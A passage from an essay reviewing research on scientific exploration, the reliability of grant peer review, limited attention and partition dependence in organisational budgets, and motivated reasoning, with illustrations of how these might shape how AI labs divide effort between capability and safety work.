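But if four players explored the other four mountains, they would average about 13 each, because all of them could use any diamond that one of them found. Each explorer could earn more, about 14.4, by staying with the ruby while the other three searched. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else, and if they all do, nobody finds a diamond.

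The players behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Revealing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5% compared with rounds with no information. The share of unknown mountains that players explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds that contained a diamond, they were 56% less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond helped a great deal.

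Competition weakened the effect. When a gem lost its value if more than three players chose it, revealing a ruby still reduced exploration but no longer reduced earnings. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. These results do not prove that free-riding caused the effect, since even a player irrationally attached to the ruby would have had to look elsewhere once someone else had taken it.

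Purely selfish players in the model would never have explored after seeing a ruby, so the real players explored more than the model predicts. They may have been curious or public-spirited, or they may have miscalculated. All the payoffs that Hoelzemann and colleagues used made the ruby the better selfish choice. A useful further test would raise the value of the diamond to 16, which would make exploring the better choice even for a selfish player. Anyone who still stayed with the ruby would then be making a mistake, unless she strongly disliked risk.

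Two cases from research on the genetic causes of disease suggest that a moderately promising early result can keep scientists from searching more widely. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Research concentrated on that gene, and scientists didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the genetic cause by 1991.

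Across several thousand diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. Hoelzemann and colleagues report a difference of 16 percentage points in their abstract and 11 in their main comparison. Some of these diseases may have no strong genetic cause to find. But even among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, it came later when the early lead was moderately promising, which suggests that the lead itself also hindered discovery.

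### What scientists believe about their own productivity

A scientist's choice of problem depends partly on how good she thinks she is. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated these beliefs from the same survey of professors by asking how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Someone who expects to do a lot with an extra dollar of funding should be willing to pay more for it. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. The estimates also account for differences in how much professors value their research, their income and their free time.

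Within a broad field, the estimated productivity of a professor at the 90th percentile is about 52 times that of one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that redistributing the same money and time could increase total scientific output by about 160%, though they regard this as a plausible upper bound.

Their method assumes that professors' beliefs are rational, so it can't detect overconfidence. Suppose one professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding and an otherwise identical colleague would pay 20. The method treats the colleague as twice as productive. If she overrates herself by a factor of two, they are equally productive, and giving her more money would gain nothing. The estimates correlate with publications, citations and grants, so they probably partly reflect ability, but successful scientists can still be overconfident.

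Most of these studies can't separate incentives and preferences from mistaken beliefs. Myers and Tham come closest to isolating incentives, because they varied the grant terms at random, so differences between the scientists can't explain the different answers. The gem experiment is the most useful for identifying mistakes, because players knew the odds and one can calculate what each should have done. The odds of success for real research projects are unknown, but a funder could ask applicants to estimate them and compare the estimates with the results a few years later. If projects that applicants gave an 80% chance succeeded only half the time, that would be fairly direct evidence of overconfidence.

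## How well do reviewers judge research proposals?

An applicant may overrate her own project, so funders usually ask other scientists to judge it. At the NIH, two to five reviewers read each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A panel of about twenty scientists then discusses the more promising applications, and every member gives a score. The NIH averages these scores and funds applications from the best score down until the money runs out. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that the NIH departs from that order only about 5% of the time.

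### How much do reviewers agree?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Two reviewers could list the same number of weaknesses and give quite different scores, which surprised the team, as Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

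The usual measure of agreement is *inter-rater reliability*, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

reliability of one reviewer = B ÷ (B + W)

reliability of the average of n reviewers = B ÷ (B + W/n)

B is the variance between proposals, and W is the variance between scores for the same proposal. A reliability of 1 means scores differ only because the proposals differ, and 0 means the scores contain no information about the proposals.

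In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) calculated this for 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.34, so if the total variance is set to 100, B is 34 and W is 66. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts W to 22, which raises the reliability to 34 ÷ (34 + 22), or 0.61. That is good by a common rule of thumb.

Pier and colleagues estimated a single reviewer's reliability at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Much of the difference probably arises because the NIH had funded all 25 applications they used. If every proposal is good, B is small, and reliability falls even if the reviewers are just as careful. With a B of 2 and a W of 66, reliability would be only 0.03. The sample was also small, at 83 ratings, and the standard method returns exactly zero whenever the proposals' average scores differ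 by less than expected by chance.

Erosheva and colleagues showed this problem in their own data. When they dropped the weaker applications and kept only the best 70% or so, their estimate of agreement between reviewers fell to about zero. This slightly overstates their case, because they picked the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they were measuring. Some applications got into the top group because their reviewers happened to be generous, which makes the average scores in that group artificially similar. The applications that Pier and colleagues studied had already won funding in separate reviews, so their result doesn't have this flaw.

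In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a better sample for studying how reviewers judge good proposals. They gave 48 NIH applications to 412 scientists, and about 26 people scored each one. The NIH had initially rejected half of the applications but later funded revised versions. Scores from three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the applicant, perhaps because they could count the applicant's papers and previous grants. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, which would need at least 17 reviewers to reach 0.5. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a panel that only counted papers would be very consistent but might still fund the wrong projects.

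The largest and newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging all of an application's reviews raised the reliability to 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability in this field, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

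Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer usually is would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Choosing specialists may not help either, since reviewers picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Some of this disagreement is useful, so low reliability overstates the amount of noise. For example, a statistician and a surgeon may notice different faults in the same clinical trial, and a funder would want to hear about both.

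In at least one apparent exception, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among experts who reviewed proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme. But scores can be close together without being informative. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score.

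Even with a reliability of 0.61, an application's success depends a lot on which reviewers it gets. Suppose a funder can pay for 10% of its applications and has two separate sets of three reviewers score every application. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 40% of the first set's top 10% would also be in the second set's top 10%, compared with 10% by chance.

Discussion doesn't obviously solve the problem. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a similar scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

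### Do better scores lead to more productive research?

Reviewers could disagree a good deal and still be right on average. Li and Agha tested this in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) by comparing the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with what the scientists went on to publish. They found that grants with better scores led to more papers and more citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The NIH converts scores into percentiles, where lower is better. Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, percentiles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant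 with above-median citations had a better percentile than one with below-median citations about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be true because the two teams studied different ranges. Li and Agha's data included grants beyond the 40th percentile, which would not be funded today. Reviewers can apparently tell a strong application from a mediocre one but have trouble ranking the strong ones. Consistent with this, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. Part of that gap arises because the cutoff was near the top of the scale, so two scores had much more room to differ below it and still count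 as agreement.

Fang and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about reviewers' scores within the top 20%. In their data, each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile earned about 96 more on average than one at the 15th. The median grant earned 128. That difference is large, but citations vary so much from grant to grant that percentile explains little of the variation. An applicant can't tell much from her percentile about how her project will turn out, but a funder that makes thousands of awards cares more about the average and could still gain something by following the scores.

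How much it would gain is unclear. Fang and colleagues found that applications at the 2nd percentile or better did noticeably well, but beyond that they found no clear differences between neighbouring percentiles. Some of the 96 citations may also be unrelated to the reviewers' judgement. Papers received about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, while the NIH became more selective, so recent grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. The NIH also often cut the budgets of projects it funded despite weak scores, which may have made them less productive. Fang and colleagues suggest choosing among the top 20% at random or by the agency's priorities.

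None of this research can measure how often reviewers make their worst mistake, which is turning down an excellent project, because a rejected proposal usually has no results to count. Papers on popular topics also get more citations, so reviewers who favoured those topics would seem better at predicting quality than they are.

### Proposals close to home and proposals unlike any other

Averaging can't remove a bias that the reviewers share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for two such biases in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 proposals, each about six pages long, with ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The twelve best won $2,500 each and had a better chance at a second round worth $1 million.

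Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were close to their own work. They measured closeness by how many keywords a proposal shared with the evaluator's papers, using the standard medical keywords that librarians assign to research. After adjusting for how harsh each evaluator was and how good each proposal was, the closest evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, or about a third of a standard deviation. Evaluators who had never published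 on endocrine disease also scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had.

Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so distance very probably caused these differences. The differences matter most when proposals competing for the same money have reviewers at different distances. If one proposal went to reviewers at the 10th percentile of distance and an equally good one went to reviewers at the 90th, the second would score about 0.7 points higher.

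Boudreau and colleagues doubt that self-interest, such as a wish to hold back rivals, explains why evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Self-interested evaluators would probably be hardest on proposals that are both close and new, since those threaten them most. But evaluators were no harder on these proposals than their closeness and novelty would separately predict. Scores also changed smoothly with distance from the evaluator's expertise, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If so, the experts' scores may be accurate and the outsiders' too generous. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody knows how good the proposals were.

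At the NIH, the economist Danielle Li found that proposals that cited members of the panel were more likely to win, which seems to suggest the opposite. But NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them openly, so they may favour people they know even while being stricter about topics they know.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. The most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty helped. In an earlier draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), the same team expressed the penalty as a drop of about seven places out of 150 for each standard deviation of novelty. Doubts about the feasibility of novel projects could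 explain only a minority of the penalty.

The evidence for the novelty penalty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Researchers can give the same proposal to close and distant evaluators, but they can't make it more novel without changing something else about it. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had to adjust for each proposal's topic, length, references and figures, and for its author's record. They had all this information for only 689 pairs, which all came from the 72 proposals written inside the university, so they could compare at most 72 different levels of novelty. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Further adjustments hardly changed the adjusted estimate, which is somewhat reassuring, but with so many adjustments and so few proposals, it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

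It is also possible that very novel ideas are worse on average. Most untried combinations are probably untried for good reason, so a reviewer who marks them down may be right. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Scientists who like disagreement

People often blame the NIH's caution on its practice of averaging reviewers' scores, which they say favors a safer idea that everyone likes fairly well over a radical one that divides reviewers. Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would choose differently if they could see all the scores.

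Carson and colleagues recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants. In each of four rounds, every participant ranked four projects for funding. The projects had titles and abstracts from real grants, but Carson and colleagues made up the 30 reviewers' scores shown with them, so that some projects had the same average as others but more disagreement. Someone who agreed with the NIH's rule would look only at the average.

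The researchers cared most about a project's average score. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. They also liked disagreement among reviewers, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores added 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. They did not particularly favour projects that split reviewers into two camps, and low scores hurt a project about as much as high scores helped it.

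Researchers whose own work was close to the project had a stronger preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about. Together with Boudreau and colleagues' result, this suggests that experts may be hard on a proposal's faults but still be willing to support it when other reviewers disagree about it.

Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences instead of a simple average would change about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if only the preferences of the closer experts were used. Budget changes also affected the choice. In a separate experiment, 250 researchers picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement than the ones they kept. When they could add a project instead, they showed no preference for disagreement.

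These choices were hypothetical, and only about 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed either experiment. The screen also showed the standard deviation beside the average, which may have encouraged people to use the standard deviation. Above all, the experiment measured scientists' preferences, so it cannot show whether projects with more disagreement turn out better.

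### Are the reviewers cautious, or is it the averaging?

If peer review is too conservative, the remedy depends on where the conservatism comes from. Suppose a funder can fund one of three projects, and three reviewers score each one. The best score is 9, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The last column adds the 0.1 points per unit of variance that the researchers Carson and colleagues studied would have given.

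| Project | Scores | Average | Variance | Average with bonus for disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Disputed | 9, 8, 3 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The average score favours Steady. Suppose Unfamiliar deserves an 8, but every reviewer takes off two points because it is unlike anything she has seen. Each reviewer's judgement is then too conservative, and no way of combining the scores can correct that. Adding reviewers with the same habit, even thirty of them, would only make the funder more confident in the wrong answer.

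Disputed loses because of the averaging, and the bonus would put it first, but this doesn't show that averaging is a mistake. Averaging doesn't penalize disagreement itself. If the third reviewer had given Disputed a 4 instead of a 3, it would have tied with Steady. If the scores are proportional to the projects' value, Steady is the better choice.

Averaging scores favors safe projects too much when the scale understates how good the best projects are. Suppose a project deserving a 9 is worth $30 million, an 8 is worth $15 million, a 7 is worth $8 million and a 3 is worth $1 million. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, Disputed is worth about $15.3 million on average and Steady only $8 million. The enthusiastic reviewer could not express this because the scale stops at 9. A funder could correct this by asking reviewers to estimate each project's value, and would not need to give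 a bonus for disagreement.

The limit on high scores does more damage when money is short, because proposals then need a higher average to be funded. If two reviewers give a project a 9 and it needs an average of 5, the third can give any score. If it needs an average of 8, the third must give at least a 6, so one sceptical reviewer can prevent it from being funded. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), quoted by Carson and colleagues, found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers had rated it highly.

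So averaging can produce conservatism, but only if novel projects look like Disputed. In Boudreau and colleagues' competition, they looked more like Unfamiliar. Scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than those for the others, so a bonus for disagreement would not have favored them. If the novelty penalty is real, it came from the individual evaluators. This evidence is from one competition at one university, and reviewers elsewhere may be more divided about new ideas.

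Discussion could also make review more conservative. Erosheva and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which scores tended to move towards the worst initial score after a panel met. If the two people who liked Disputed lowered their scores to 6 while the sceptic stayed at 3, its average would fall from 6.7 to 5. Its variance would fall from 6.9 to 2, so the bonus would no longer be enough to get it funded. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators never met, so their experiment couldn't measure this effect. A funder that kept the scores from before and after each meeting could check whether discussion lowers the scores of novel proposals more than those of ordinary ones.

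## What happens when decision-makers cannot attend to everything?

Grant reviewers see every proposal, but a manager who sets a budget usually chooses among the options that people bring to her. An option nobody brings gets no money, however well she judges the rest. Suppose a lab has ten possible projects and its director hears about six, picked at random. Even if she ranks those six perfectly, she has a 40% chance of missing the best of the ten.

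The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people can't consider every alternative or consequence, so they reason within a small part of the problem. He called this *bounded rationality*. Simon later wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Hope and colleagues apply this to scientists, and argue that too much information pushes them into narrower areas and worsens biases such as fixation on one approach.

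People underrate possibilities that a list leaves out, even when the list has a catch-all category for them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people, including experts, to judge the probabilities of different reasons why a system might fail, such as why a car might not start. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that when some causes were removed from the list, people moved too little of their probability to "all other causes" and assigned the rest to the causes still listed. A list of ways an AI model might fail could plausibly mislead its readers in the same way.

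### How organisations direct attention

Simon thought organisations exist partly to cope with this limit. Senior people make broad decisions that narrow the choices of those below them, and each department focuses on its own tasks. This saves a lot of effort, but it also affects what people notice. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, cite a 1958 study in which executives looking at a business situation mainly noticed what concerned their own departments.

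In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) explains company behaviour in terms of managers' limited attention. What managers do depends on which problems and solutions they focus on. Their focus depends on their situation, which the company's rules, resources and relationships largely determine. A manager might therefore worry about a safety problem in a meeting about safety and forget it an hour later in a meeting about a product launch.

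Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues as evidence that situations matter. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least of all when there was a single piece of litter on the ground, which apparently reminded them that littering is wrong. Ocasio also draws on Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions at a large American company. Proposals passed through several levels of management, each of which paid attention to different issues. A proposal could presumably fail because one level never considered the issue that made it valuable.

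The theory is plausible but hard to test. Ocasio's definition of attention includes noticing a problem, interpreting it and spending time on it, so researchers can explain almost any decision afterwards as a matter of attention. A better test would shift attention without changing the merits of the options, for example by reordering them on an agenda.

### Does the order of the agenda matter?

In *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues studied a large multinational professional service firm where a panel considered funding proposals in a close to random order. Staff could apply for money for small research and development projects. One applicant wanted £48,000 for software to predict how glazing behaves in an explosion, and another wanted £10,000 for an online community of rail engineers. One of the panel's five senior managers introduced each proposal,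 and the panel discussed it and reached a consensus before moving on to the next.

The panel's secretary grouped proposals by practice area, such as acoustics or bridges. Within each area she sorted them by surname or application number, in ascending, descending or random order. The panel members didn't know which method she had used. Criscuolo and colleagues studied 588 decisions from 16 meeting days between 2006 and 2008. The panel rejected 28.7% of these proposals, funded 37.8% in full and funded the rest in part.

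After funding a proposal, the panel was less generous to the next one. Among proposals that received money, the share of the request granted was about 23% lower, so an applicant who would otherwise have received £38,400 of the £48,000 she requested would get about £29,600. Around the 57th proposal in a long meeting, the reduction was about 55%. There is weaker evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that the panel was also more likely to reject the next proposal outright.

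To rule out differences in quality, Criscuolo and colleagues checked that proposals with features that attract funding, such as a good fit with the company's strategy, were not clustered in the sequence. They also estimated each proposal's quality from its features and its applicant's record. Proposals that followed a funded one were slightly better on this measure, which should have earned them more money. Finally, they shuffled the order 10,000 times on a computer, and fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced an effect as strong as the one they observed.

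The cause is less certain. Criscuolo and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The panel may have believed in the *law of small numbers*, the mistaken expectation that even short sequences will be well mixed. After a good proposal, its members would expect a bad one. Consistent with this, the reduction was somewhat larger when the panel had funded both of the previous two proposals, though the evidence for the difference is weak.
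- A strong proposal may have made the next one look worse by contrast. But the better the previous proposal was, the *more* money the next one received.
- The panel may have had a quota in mind. It often struggled to spend its whole budget, and the effect remained after adjusting for the money left. It also faded quickly, so that a decision three places earlier made no clear difference.
- The panel may have been learning what standard to apply as it went along. The effect remained after adjusting for how each proposal compared with the earlier ones.

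Criscuolo and colleagues favour the law of small numbers as the explanation, but acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to distinguish from contrast in data like these. An informal quota within each practice area also seems possible. Neighbouring proposals often came from the same area, so a panel that felt it had funded enough acoustics work would be less likely to fund the next acoustics proposal. That effect would also fade as the panel moved on to another area. The study adjusted for the number of proposals in each area, but not for how many of them the panel had already funded.

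The effect grew as meetings went on and was larger when the member introducing a proposal had a lot of other material to present, which suggests that limited attention played a part. Criscuolo and colleagues reasonably attribute this to mental fatigue, though they didn't measure it. They also had little information on how the projects turned out, so they can't say how much the company lost.

In this company the sequence effect was mostly noise, because the order was nearly random and hurt different proposals each time. A fixed order could create a bias against the same kind of proposal. If a lab's committee always heard capability requests first and approved most of them, safety requests would regularly come after an approval and late in the meeting.

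### How the list of options affects the budget

A budget can also depend on how the options are grouped. *Partition dependence* is the tendency to spread a budget evenly over whatever categories are listed. Fox and colleagues think people start with an even split and then adjust too little for differences between the options. Dividing a category in two therefore tends to increase the total it receives.

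Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo tested this in preliminary studies from 2004, which Fox and colleagues report. They asked executive MBA students to allocate capital in an imaginary company with three divisions. Home Care had units in the United States, Europe and Latin America, Beauty Care had units in the United States and Europe, and Health Care had only an American unit. One group divided the money among the three divisions, and the other divided it among the six units. Both groups read about the same company, and Health Care was the same option for both.

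The median student gave Health Care 33% when it was one of three options and 20% when it was one of six. An even split would have given it 33.3% and 16.7%. The company's prospects didn't depend on the list of options, so at least one group was probably misallocating money, though nobody can say which figure was right.

The same thing could happen with research teams. Suppose a lab director has $100 million for five teams, four working on capability and one on safety. She then reorganises the same people and projects into two capability teams and three safety teams. If she splits the money evenly among the teams both times, safety's share rises from 20% to 60%.

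Real directors would not be that mechanical. Suppose she thinks safety deserves 30%, and ends up partway between that and an even split:

safety share = w × (safety teams ÷ all teams) + (1 − w) × 30%

The weight w is how strongly the even split pulls on her, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Teams on her list | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four capability, one safety | 30% | 25% | 20% |
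| Two capability, three safety | 30% | 45% | 60% |

At w = 0.5, the reorganisation moves $20 million to safety even though her opinion of safety hasn't changed. Whoever draws the organisation chart may therefore have more influence over the budget than anyone intended. But an even split can't fully explain how real labs allocate resources. It would produce Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute only if safety were one of about 17 entries on the list.

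Savers behave similarly with their own money. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) asked university employees to divide retirement savings between two funds. When the choices were a stock fund and a bond fund, they put 54% in stocks on average. When the choices were a stock fund and a fund that was half stocks and half bonds, they put 46% in the first and 54% in the second, so 73% of their savings went into stocks (46 + 54 ÷ 2). They probably didn't realize that the choice of funds had changed how much risk they were taking.

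Judgements of probability also depend on how the possible outcomes are listed. Fox and Clemen (2004) asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study decisions professionally, how large their society would be in five years. Half saw five ranges with only one above 1,000 members, and their median probability for more than 1,000 was 12%. The other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000, and their probabilities for those four added up to 27%.

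Knowing more about a subject weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In another of Fox and Clemen's studies, MBA students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the median estimate rose from 25% to 50% when that range was split into three categories. For the Jakarta index, which most knew nothing about, it rose from 25% to 75%, exactly what an even split across all the categories would give. Many dangers from AI are probably closer to the Jakarta index in how little people know about them, so a lab's estimate of a risk could depend heavily on how finely its staff divide the list.

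Companies may also have good reasons to spread money evenly. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* surveyed 115 finance chiefs of diversified Western European companies in 2010. Many recognised that their companies often spread capital more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. The main reason was that people inside and outside the company read meaning into budgets. For example, a division's staff might take a budget cut as a sign that headquarters had given up on the division.

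This is a serious alternative explanation for even budgets in real companies. But finance chiefs may not notice their own habits, and only 11.6% of those contacted answered. It also doesn't explain the results from the MBA students, who had no staff to reassure and still changed their allocations when the list changed.

### Why measurable work attracts attention

Criscuolo and colleagues studied real research decisions, whereas the evidence for partition dependence comes mostly from imaginary budgets, savings and forecasts. Applying partition dependence to research teams therefore requires a fairly small inference. Concluding that measurable work draws attention away from safety at AI labs requires a larger one, because the evidence for that effect comes from other kinds of work.

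Some of that evidence comes from a 1954 study by Simon and his collaborators of the accounting departments of seven organisations, as described by Jonaityte and Warglien. Managers used accounts to see how well they were doing and to decide which problems to look into. They tended to investigate figures that differed from what they expected. A project that has no figures can't draw attention this way, so it is easy to overlook.

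Capability researchers can often test a model every day and see whether its score has risen. The success of safety work is harder to see, because it may consist of an accident that never happens. Suppose a safety team halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 4% to 2%. The lab would have a 96% chance of avoiding one in a given year without the team and a 98% chance with it. Ten years without a serious accident would be only about 1.2 times as likely with the team (82%) as without it (66%), so an executive who judged the team by whether accidents occurred would learn almost nothing in a decade.

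Rewards can make people divide their attention more unevenly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that paying people more for one task draws their attention away from their other tasks. Jonaityte and Warglien cite supporting evidence that workers paid by the piece are less likely to help their colleagues. Psychologists have also found that people more quickly notice things associated with rewards, and that these things can distract them even when irrelevant to the task.

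But the piece-rate workers may have made a deliberate choice. Jonaityte and Warglien say that it will take more research to separate rational calculation from limited attention. The difference matters for a lab that pays bonuses for benchmark scores. A regular reminder might help researchers who have forgotten about safety, but not those who neglect it because it earns them no bonus.

Some safety work also produces scores. A lab can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how many hacking tasks it completes. Managers may therefore favour these tests over safety work that is harder to measure, such as looking for kinds of deception that nobody has thought to test for. This would be a version of the streetlight effect within safety research.

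Executives can also choose what to measure. In a 1991 study of 19 major companies, Robert Simons found that top managers used their control systems to focus attention on the uncertainties that mattered most to their strategy. An executive who worries about a particular danger can ask for a weekly report on it. Executives therefore probably favor measurable work most when none of them is already worried about such a danger.

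### When it makes sense to ignore things

Ignoring information is often efficient. Reading and thinking take time, and an organisation that considered everything would never reach a decision. Suppose it costs $1,000 of a director's time to read a proposal in full. From the summary, she thinks there is a 2% chance that reading it would change her decision, and that the change would be worth $20,000. Reading it is then worth $400 on average, so she should skip it. She will sometimes miss a good project this way, but that doesn't make skipping the proposal a mistake.

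Even a crude rule like an equal split may be sensible when the sums are small and nobody knows which option is best. That reasoning applies less well to the director with five teams, because she could easily check whether a different grouping would change her mind.

The argument for ignoring a proposal also depends on what is at stake. If a better decision would be worth $4 million, the director should read the proposal whenever there is more than a 1 in 4,000 chance that it would change her mind. A habit of skimming that works well for ordinary projects could work poorly for those that might prevent a rare disaster. She also needs some idea of the stakes before she reads, which a short summary may not give her.

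Decision-makers can also save attention by dealing with goals one at a time. Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that companies handle conflicting goals this way, for example by first keeping production steady and then turning to what customers want. The chemical industry seems to have done something similar with pollution. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a history of corporate environmentalism from 1960 to 1993, which found that particular events shifted the industry's attention and set off changes in its behaviour.

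Waiting for an accident before acting is reasonable if the first one is small and the company can learn from it. OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face incident may be an example. Waiting is a bad way to deal with a danger whose first accident could be catastrophic.

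## Do people judge the evidence in favour of their own projects?

A company can learn from an accident or a bad test result only if its staff accept it as evidence against their own work, and they may not want to. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the best-known account of this problem, distinguishes people who want the right answer from people with a "directional goal", who want to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal still reason, often carefully, but their wish affects which facts they think of and how hard they test those facts.

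### How a wish affects a judgement

If a chemist hopes that her new drug is safe, the hope may first lead her to ask whether it is safe rather than whether it is dangerous, and people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. She then remembers the reassuring facts more easily, such as the clean result in rats before the odd one in dogs. If she needs more reassurance, she may come up with a theory about why dogs react badly to this kind of compound. She also holds the dog study to a higher standard, complaining that it used only a few animals even though the rat study used no more.

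Finally, she considers whether her case would persuade somebody with no stake in the drug. If it wouldn't, she accepts that the drug is dangerous. If it would, she feels she has been objective, because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different facts if she had wanted the other answer.

There is some evidence that people's preferences affect both what they recall and how they judge research. In one experiment, people led to think that introverts do better in life recalled their own introverted behaviour faster than people led to think that extraverts do better. In another, people read about a study showing that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who would have preferred the opposite result (heavy coffee drinkers in the first case, light ones in the second) listed fewer strengths in the study's methods, but they could still tell its stronger features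 from its weaker ones.

An experiment with a trivia game shows both the bias and its limits. Students watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of questions, and expected to play either with him or against him. Those who expected to play against him rated his knowledge lower, attributed more of his score to luck and thought the average student would also do well. They still rated him above average, because a perfect score is hard to explain away. People also need enough information to support the judgement they want. In one study, expecting to date a woman didn't lead men to rate her as more likeable when they knew little beyond her taste in food and colours. Early research results are often detailed and open to several interpretations, so they probably leave a lot of room for wishful judgement.

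Many of these experiments tested students, with little at stake. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan says some researchers have found that expert scientists are also prone to motivated reasoning, at least sometimes.

Caring about the truth reduces this bias less than one might hope. People who expect to defend a judgement to others reason more carefully, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could make the bias worse in someone who also wants a particular answer, because thinking harder would help them justify it, but nobody had properly tested this when she wrote. In one experiment, telling people to be objective did not stop them from judging research they disagreed with more harshly. Asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

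### Lying and escalation

Suppose the evidence indicates a 60% chance that a drug has a serious side effect. A manager who lies believes the chance is 60% but reports 20%. A manager with a motivated belief sincerely believes it is 20% and reports that. A third manager may believe and report 60%, but continue the project because her team has already spent $90 million.

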